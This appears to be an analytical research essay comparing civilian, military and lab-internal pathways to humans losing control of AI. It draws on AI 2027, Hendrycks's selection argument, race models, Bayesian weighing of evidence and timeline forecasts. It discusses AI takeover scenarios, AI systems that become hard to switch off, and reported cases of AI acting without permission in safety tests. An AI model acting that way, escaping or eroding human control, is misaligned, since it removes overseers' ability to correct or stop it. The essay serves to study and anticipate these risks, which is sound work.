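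Chinese models therefore seem to be three to ten months behind American ones. That fits China's lag of about six months in both scenarios before its spies steal American models. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expected the lag to reach as much as nine months because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better one's answers). But China has dozens of developers that take turns in the lead, as Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, so trouble at one wouldn't stop the rest.

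All these comparisons cover released models, but AI 2027's scenario depends on companies' internal models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gaps between companies' private models could be larger or smaller than the gaps between their public ones.

The evidence on takeoff speed is mixed but has moved towards a fast takeoff. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at roughly 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later data raised the figure to about 75%. After METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately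 slow development.

METR's estimate covers only Anthropic. If the company's rivals are speeding up just as much, they could stay a few weeks behind even as the difference in ability grows. If they aren't, the field could go from several leaders to one before public rankings show it.

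## Does competition select for handing over control in business and in war alike?

Firms and armies could hand control to AI without anyone wanting that outcome, if those that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition works this way both in business and between countries. The argument relies on three conditions for natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

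- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions involves genes, and web browsers meet them too. Internet Explorer lost users as newer websites stopped working in it, and Microsoft eventually replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. A design can therefore spread because rivals copy it, not only because they go out of business.

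Suppose a hundred insurers let AI settle small claims without human approval, each up to a different limit. Each insurer keeps its limit unless a competitor seems to be doing better. Those with high limits pay customers faster and need fewer staff, so they grow, and others copy their limits. After ten years the typical limit is far higher, although no manager planned to take people out of the insurance business and the AI has no aims of its own.

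Hendrycks expects human checks to disappear in much the same way. People inspect the AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the company drops the inspections to save time and money.

He also claims that competition will make the AI itself selfish, meaning that it will behave in ways that spread it at people's expense, whether or not it intends to. A company is more likely to switch off a system that is easy to remove than one its daily work depends on, so systems that are hard to remove become more common, even if none of them resists. This claim is separate from the one about handing over authority, since firms could give more and more authority to AI that stayed obedient.

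### A contest between two teams

The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that such an argument needs a formal model, like the many in evolutionary biology and economics. An online commenter on the gradual disempowerment paper offered a very simple one. Two teams of people and AI compete, and whichever is more powerful at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but insists that its people stay in charge. The commenter predicted that team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

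The outcome depends heavily on the commenter's rule that only one team survives. Suppose both teams start with 100 units of power. A grows 1% a week because nobody has to approve its AI's decisions, while B stays level. Under that rule, B is eliminated after a week, when A leads by 101 to 100. If both teams survive, A has about 168 units after a year, or 63% of the total, and 93% of the total after five years.

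Accidents can reverse this. At 1% a week, A doubles its power in about 70 weeks, so halving its power in an accident every 70 weeks would cancel the advantage. With one such accident a year, A would fall behind. If each accident destroyed 90% of A's power, one every four and a half years would cancel the advantage.

These figures apply only if each accident halves A's power and leaves B's unchanged. If every accident halved B's power as well, A would still be 68% ahead after a year, however many accidents there were, so competition between the teams would not discourage them.

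A large group of firms can also absorb failures that would ruin any one of them. Suppose a thousand firms remove human approval and each grows 1% a week, but 0.5% of them go bankrupt every week. About 23% fail within a year, but the survivors grow enough to make the group 29% more powerful.

A sceptic in the comments replied that keeping people in charge might put B at very little disadvantage. If AI reliably does what people want, B's AI can seek power just as A's does and still let B's people decide how to use it. If AI isn't reliable, B has to spend time making it so. The sceptic imagined that B was equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. A month's delay for safety work would leave B in front a third of the time, and the work might have a 50% chance of success. B would then win with its people in charge one time in six, instead of one time in two.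 That is a serious loss, but it would happen only once.

The disagreement is largely over whether keeping people in charge is a one-off cost or a permanent one. Another commenter compared two firms that each spend $10,000 a month, one on a person and five AI workers and the other on ten AI workers. The person is expensive for a firm that small, but would add only 0.5% to the costs of a firm with 1,000 AI workers. A large firm can therefore keep a human owner who sets the goals at little cost, but having people approve every decision remains expensive because the number of reviewers has to grow with the number of AI workers.

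Reviewers also have to keep up their skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it. A team could have a person sign off on every decision and still lose control, unless it also paid for regular practice.

### When does caution pay?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which careless teams work faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Suppose carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the chance of a setback is 60%, and the prize is worth 1. Two careful teams average 0.5 each. Two careless teams finish sooner, which raises the prize's value to 1.5, but they keep it only 40% of the time, so they average 0.3 each. A careless team racing a careful one averages 0.6, and the careful team gets nothing.

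A team that meets careful and careless teams equally often averages 0.25 by being careful and 0.45 by being careless. Teams copy whatever does better, so eventually all of them are careless and get 0.3, instead of the 0.5 they would get if all were careful.

More generally, let *s* be the speed of a careless team and *p* its chance of a setback. Caution is better for everyone when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, but it spreads only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *p* is between the two thresholds, competition leads to an outcome that is worse for every team.

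This result holds when a large prize is close. If the prize is distant and teams depend mainly on what they earn along the way, careful teams do better than careless ones even at a 60% risk. Most businesses depend on regular sales, so caution can benefit them. A country fighting for survival, or a company that expects to build superintelligence within a year, is more like a team racing for a single large prize.

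Real people may respond less to the size of the risk than the model assumes. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a similar game in pairs. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. An unplanned analysis suggested that they were reacting to their rivals, as they were more likely to take a risk after the other player had taken one and when they were behind. Playing a game is very different from making decisions in a war, but the result suggests that fear of falling behind can spread a practice before any competitor has failed.

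### How do markets and wars differ?

| | Business | War |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Often hundreds of firms | Usually a few serious rivals |
| Tests of performance | Daily, through sales and costs | Rare, except during a long war |
| Cost of failure | Bankruptcy or compensation, with some harm to outsiders | Defeat, dead soldiers and dead civilians |
| Who can forbid a practice | Governments and courts | Commanders and governments, but nobody above them |
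| Past restraint | Safety rules, as in aviation | Treaties, as on nuclear weapons |

Firms soon find out whether removing human approval is profitable. In peacetime, armies mostly don't find out whether it helps them because, as Gartzke points out in *Blood and Robots*, nobody can be sure what force will achieve until it is used, and rivals are tempted to exaggerate their strength. An army can therefore keep an outdated system for decades, or buy a bad AI system that does well in exercises. In a long war, armies find out faster. In Ukraine, for example, jamming quickly shows which drones can operate without a radio link.

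Armies don't always wait for experience, though. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states speeds up the adoption of new technology, because countries want to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. A convincing demonstration by a rival might be enough to make an army adopt a technology.

Failure is easier to survive in business than in war. If an insurer's AI pays so many fraudulent claims that the company collapses, its customers can move to another insurer, and other firms learn from the mistake. A country can't switch to another army if its own fails, which should make its generals more cautious. The risk of friendly fire also gives them reason for caution. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Armies suffer less when they kill civilians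 abroad than when they kill their own troops, so military competition gives them less reason to prevent those civilian deaths.

Fear of defeat can outweigh this caution. Hendrycks imagines leaders who think that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control, while refusing means certain defeat. If autonomy would bring victory in the other 90% of cases, they should refuse only if losing control would be more than ten times as bad as losing the war. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their nation may not think losing control would be that much worse.

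Within one country, a military practice is easier to stop than a commercial one. A defence ministry is often the only buyer, so it can refuse any weapon that fires without approval, and a commander can ban a practice with a single order. The ministry or commander can impose AI on a whole force just as quickly, but nobody has that authority across countries.

Rules have restrained dangerous competition before. Hendrycks notes that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years while aircraft needed strict official approval, and that cooperation against nuclear proliferation stopped several countries from developing the bomb. AI in weapons would be harder to restrain by treaty, because inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can change whether a drone waits for human approval.

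### Don't people do the selecting?

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions but doubt that this will make AI selfish. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, and breeders have produced meek, obedient dogs by choosing which ones reproduce. Companies likewise choose which AI systems to develop and release, and can discard any that seem deceptive or power-seeking.

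The comparison with domestication is a good reply to the claim about selfish AI, but it is weaker evidence that people will keep their authority. Breeders get the traits they choose, and many buyers will choose AI that acts without asking for approval. Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. An army could select AI for killing, much as some people have bred dogs for fighting.

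Their reply also depends on people continuing to choose. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in open environments without human control. Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the ecosystem scenarios are further away than *Evolvable AI* suggests. But he and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI which copied itself freely and competed for resources would be very dangerous. A company that lets its models design their own successors gives up some of a breeder's control, even if those models plan the next generation carefully.

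### Can safety be an advantage?

Sometimes the safer competitor wins. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Boudry and Friederich point out that the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

Passengers share the risk of a crash, though, and crashes are hard to hide. A customer whose insurer removes human approval may notice only that claims take less time. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because people use it for so many purposes and engineers poorly understand how it works inside. Competition may make AI even harder to understand. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder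 to interpret. Hendrycks says aviation rules are "written in blood" and wants rules for AI before the accidents happen.

Rivals can also hold back together. In Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, the most successful strategy is to copy the other side after a first move that is safe when the risk is 90% and unsafe when it is 60%. Copying can sustain caution only if each side sees what the other is doing, which is easier for airlines than for armies. Competition also doesn't have to lead to a single outcome. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas collects cases of premodern societies whose technology developed in surprisingly different directions.

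### Sooner in business, more completely in war

The selection argument implies that businesses will hand over control sooner than militaries, because they can try it cheaply, see the results within months and copy whichever rival does best. The handover would probably be uneven, since a firm that keeps human approval may survive with fewer customers, and a regulator can require approval in hospitals without requiring it in warehouses.

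Armies would probably hand over control later than firms, because peace gives them few results to copy and a failed experiment could lose them a war. But if fighting showed that waiting for human approval loses battles, an army that still required approval might not survive, whereas a firm could survive as a smaller competitor. Every serious rival would be under pressure to remove approval wherever speed decides the outcome, and could do so across its whole force at once. In those tasks, the handover could be more complete than in business. Without such evidence, or if governments agreed on limits they could check, armies might keep more human control than firms.

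Commercial use of AI could also speed up the military handover. A general may trust software that thousands of companies have used for years, as in the haulage example. But that software wouldn't have faced an enemy jamming its signals or feeding it false targets, so its good record would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a war.

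## What evidence would tell the pathways apart?

An observation favours one pathway over another only if it is more likely on that pathway. If firms hand over control before armies do, that is weak evidence for the civilian pathway, because firms would probably do so first even if people eventually lost control in a war.

### Weighing an observation

Bayes' rule turns this principle into arithmetic. Let *C* and *M* stand for losing control on the civilian and military pathways, and *E* for an observation. In odds form, the rule is:

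P(*M* | *E*) ÷ P(*C* | *E*) = [P(*M*) ÷ P(*C*)] × [P(*E* | *M*) ÷ P(*E* | *C*)]

The left side is the odds of the military pathway against the civilian one after the observation. The first bracket is the odds before it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the observation is on the military pathway than on the civilian one. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

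Suppose people are going to lose control at some point, and the question is only in which setting the point of no return will fall. The observation is that armies let AI act without approval before firms do. All the numbers are invented:

| | Civilian | Military | Lab-internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the observation | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of the observation on this pathway | 5% | 30% | 10% |
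| The two multiplied | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Probability after the observation | 17% | 50% | 33% |

The observation is six times as likely on the military pathway as on the civilian one, so it moves the odds of military to civilian from 1:2 to 3:1. If firms had gone first instead, that result would have had a 95% chance on the civilian pathway and a 70% chance on the military one. This less surprising result would have changed the odds little, because it is only about 1.4 times as likely on the civilian pathway as on the military one.

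The answer depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the chance of the observation is 15% on the civilian pathway and 20% on the lab-internal one, the lab-internal pathway leads with a final probability of 40%, and the other two have 30% each. If the original chances are kept but the military pathway starts at 5%, with the rest split equally between the other two, its final probability is only 17%. Nobody has data that would rule out any of these numbers.

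Another easy mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the armies also automate their weapons factories, and this is as likely on each pathway as the earlier change was. Multiplying the odds again would raise the probability of the military pathway from 50% to 78%. But if one war scare caused both changes, the second adds very little evidence.

The percentages don't measure how likely people are to lose control at all. For example, an accident with armed drones might make the military pathway seem the most likely of the three, but also frighten governments into withdrawing the drones, which could make losing control less likely overall.

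### What each pathway predicts

| Observation | Civilian | Military | Lab-internal | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to act without approval | Firms and public offices first | Firms or commands first | An AI company's own research agents first | High if commands go first |
| Government takeover of AI companies | Rare or late | Early, to beat a rival | After a scare, if at all | Moderate |
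| Work that people can't take back | Supply chains, payments, administration | Air defence, targeting, military supply | AI research and little else | High |
| Where serious incidents start | Markets and public services | False alarms and mistaken attacks | Tests and internal use | Moderate |
| Automated arms production | Late, after civilian factories | Before the point of no return | Mostly after the point of no return | High if the order is clear |
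| Speed of AI research | Slow enough for wide adoption first | Fast or slow | Sharp acceleration | High |
| Fast adoption of AI everywhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Fear of rivals as a reason not to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| New models passing safety tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

People often cite the last three as signs that their preferred scenario is coming true. Rising AI sales, for instance, fit Critch's production web, but they also fit AI 2027, where OpenBrain needs customers to pay for its data centres.

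The worst known cases of AI systems acting without permission in 2026 started in safety and hacking tests, which fits the lab-internal pathway. But this pattern partly reflects who looks for such cases and publishes them. AI companies searched their own records and published what they found, while an army would probably keep a similar case secret and a bank might record it as fraud or a software fault.

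A government takeover of an AI company would not by itself show which pathway was under way. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the US government steps in out of concern about both safety and China. Officials' next actions would be more informative, such as whether they sent the company's models to weapons designers or to safety researchers.

Governments could test for lost skills without waiting for a crisis. A city could run its deliveries for a weekend without AI, and an army could hold an exercise with its targeting software switched off. If the deliveries failed and the exercise went well, that would be much better evidence about dependence than any count of AI users.

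### Pathways that lead into one another

Bayes' rule, as used above, assumes that exactly one pathway is right. But one pathway can follow the other, as in the haulage example and AI 2027. Someone in AI 2027 who saw only the automated armies of 2028 might conclude that the military pathway had been right all along.

The example avoids this problem by asking only where the point of no return falls. The same evidence can support a different answer to a different question. Automated arms factories are good evidence about where coercive power will change hands, but weak evidence about where the failure began. Treating whole sequences as the hypotheses would produce 27 of them, since each of the three questions about place has three possible answers, and there is far too little evidence to choose among that many.

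### Why detailed stories feel likely

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability, although the invasion and the break together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

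AI 2027 includes dated events, a leaked memo and a 6–4 vote, and each such detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their scenario one of many possible futures and their task impossible. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which would mean about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

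A pathway can be likely even when a particular story about it is unlikely, because many other stories follow the same pathway. A company could still lose control of its AI if the real committee voted 7–3, or if there were no committee. The gradual accounts contain fewer dates and names, so they may feel less real than they should. This also makes them harder to prove wrong. Christiano's 2019 post, for example, sets no deadlines that could be missed.

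### How AI 2027 has held up

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's claims about 2025, the overall pace of 65% hid large differences between subjects:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
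- OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, four months after companies reach that value in the scenario.
- The leading American companies were up to two months apart, whereas the scenario put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind.

Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gives an overall figure of 65%. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concern computing power, and averaging all 15 separately gives 75%.

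Most of these claims are about speed, which only indirectly helps to tell the pathways apart. The small gap between companies is more useful because it makes one company less likely to gain a decisive lead unnoticed, though it also gives each company less time to investigate a suspicious model. The claims that matter most are the hardest to grade. A reader of the grading post on LessWrong pointed out that nobody can mark "the model was aligned" right or wrong until something goes badly wrong.

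For the lab-internal pathway, the most important graded claim is how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts noted that the forecasters themselves estimated this speed-up at only 17% of what they had predicted. By November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic, the forecasters put it five months ahead of the scenario. The two estimates use different methods, but the result changed from far behind to ahead of schedule in nine months, which makes this claim a weak basis for judging the whole scenario.

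Race-centred forecasts have a mixed record too. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* graded eight major predictions from Aschenbrenner's essay in mid-2026. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong. That error weakens his case for a race between states, because a country can't keep a long lead through secrecy if anyone can download a model only a few months behind. The scorecard also lists what evidence would reverse each grade, which more scenario writers should do.

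### How soon could AI take over AI research?

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their forecasts. They admitted that relying on METR's time horizons has a serious weakness, because nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that AI able to replace human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

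In November, five days after METR published its study, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027. They inferred from the study that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even in their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

A surprise like this could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose the speed-up had a 4% chance of being real, and METR would report it 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The report would raise the chance only to 25%. Lifland and colleagues updated much further, which makes sense only if they trust METR's measurement more, or their own model less, than in this example.

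There are reasons for both. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled overall progress:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If computing power grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as they used to.
2. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, the increase in researchers' work has to be the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
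3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's benchmark figure was 1.9 times the earlier pace for Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 times when it included all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the apparent speed-up isn't real. Its models may also be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

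Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In a debate with Kokotajlo (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he said they disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips, which produces better AI that finds still more. Erdil doesn't think the evidence shows that the loop would run for long.

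The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicts even slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel answered in April and May, before METR's study.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
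| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it comes this century |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it comes this century |

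Some of the gap between the forecasts comes from their use of different milestones. AI could take over AI research years before it was better than nearly every lawyer and accountant. But Kokotajlo and Erdil both gave forecasts for an intelligence explosion, so those can be tested against each other, though slowly. If 2028 ends without an explosion, the odds will shift towards Erdil by a factor of only about 1.6, because Kokotajlo also thought that outcome quite possible. If one happens by then, the odds will shift towards Kokotajlo by a factor of at least 2.5.

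Forecasts of faster AI progress have recently been more accurate than slower ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as the progress they expected in six months took six to 18. But 18 months is a short period, and not every forecast erred in the same direction. Respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* overestimated the top SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 (88%, against an actual 81%) but underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

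A deliberate slowdown would make it hard to judge forecasts of fast AI progress. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic delayed training its next model in late November and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. OpenAI also called for a slower pace but gave no details. If 2027 passes without AI that can replace researchers, the forecasters may have been wrong about the technology, or companies may have slowed down in response to the forecasts.

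### Which pathway do shorter timelines favour?

Shorter timelines make the lab-internal pathway more likely, because AI companies can use a new model for research the day they finish it, while everyone else takes years to reorganise around it. If AI research were automated in 2027, most firms would still employ people who could do their work without AI. The American military's planned command for autonomous weapons isn't due to reach initial capability until October 2027.

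Short timelines would make the civilian pathway, more than the military one, less plausible. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that even if AI begins to improve itself, no milestone inside a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, the economy would still depend on people when the most dangerous systems appeared. Erdil's median of 2040 would leave about 14 years for firms to lose their skilled staff and for armies to replace their equipment, which is much closer to the time the gradual accounts assume.

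Christiano's change of view seems to support the same conclusion, since he wrote the best-known gradual account and now warns of a takeover that starts inside a company. But *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents both Christiano's new predictions and the AI Futures Project's update as reactions to METR's study. If so, they partly rest on the same evidence, which concerns a single company that redacted most of what METR found informative.

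An emergency could also speed up adoption elsewhere. In AI 2027, officials consult Agent-5 for hours a day within weeks of its completion, so even a very fast scenario can reach its point of no return in government offices. Short timelines are much weaker evidence about where an AI would gain coercive power, because a system that took over its developer in 2027 would still face armies with human crews.
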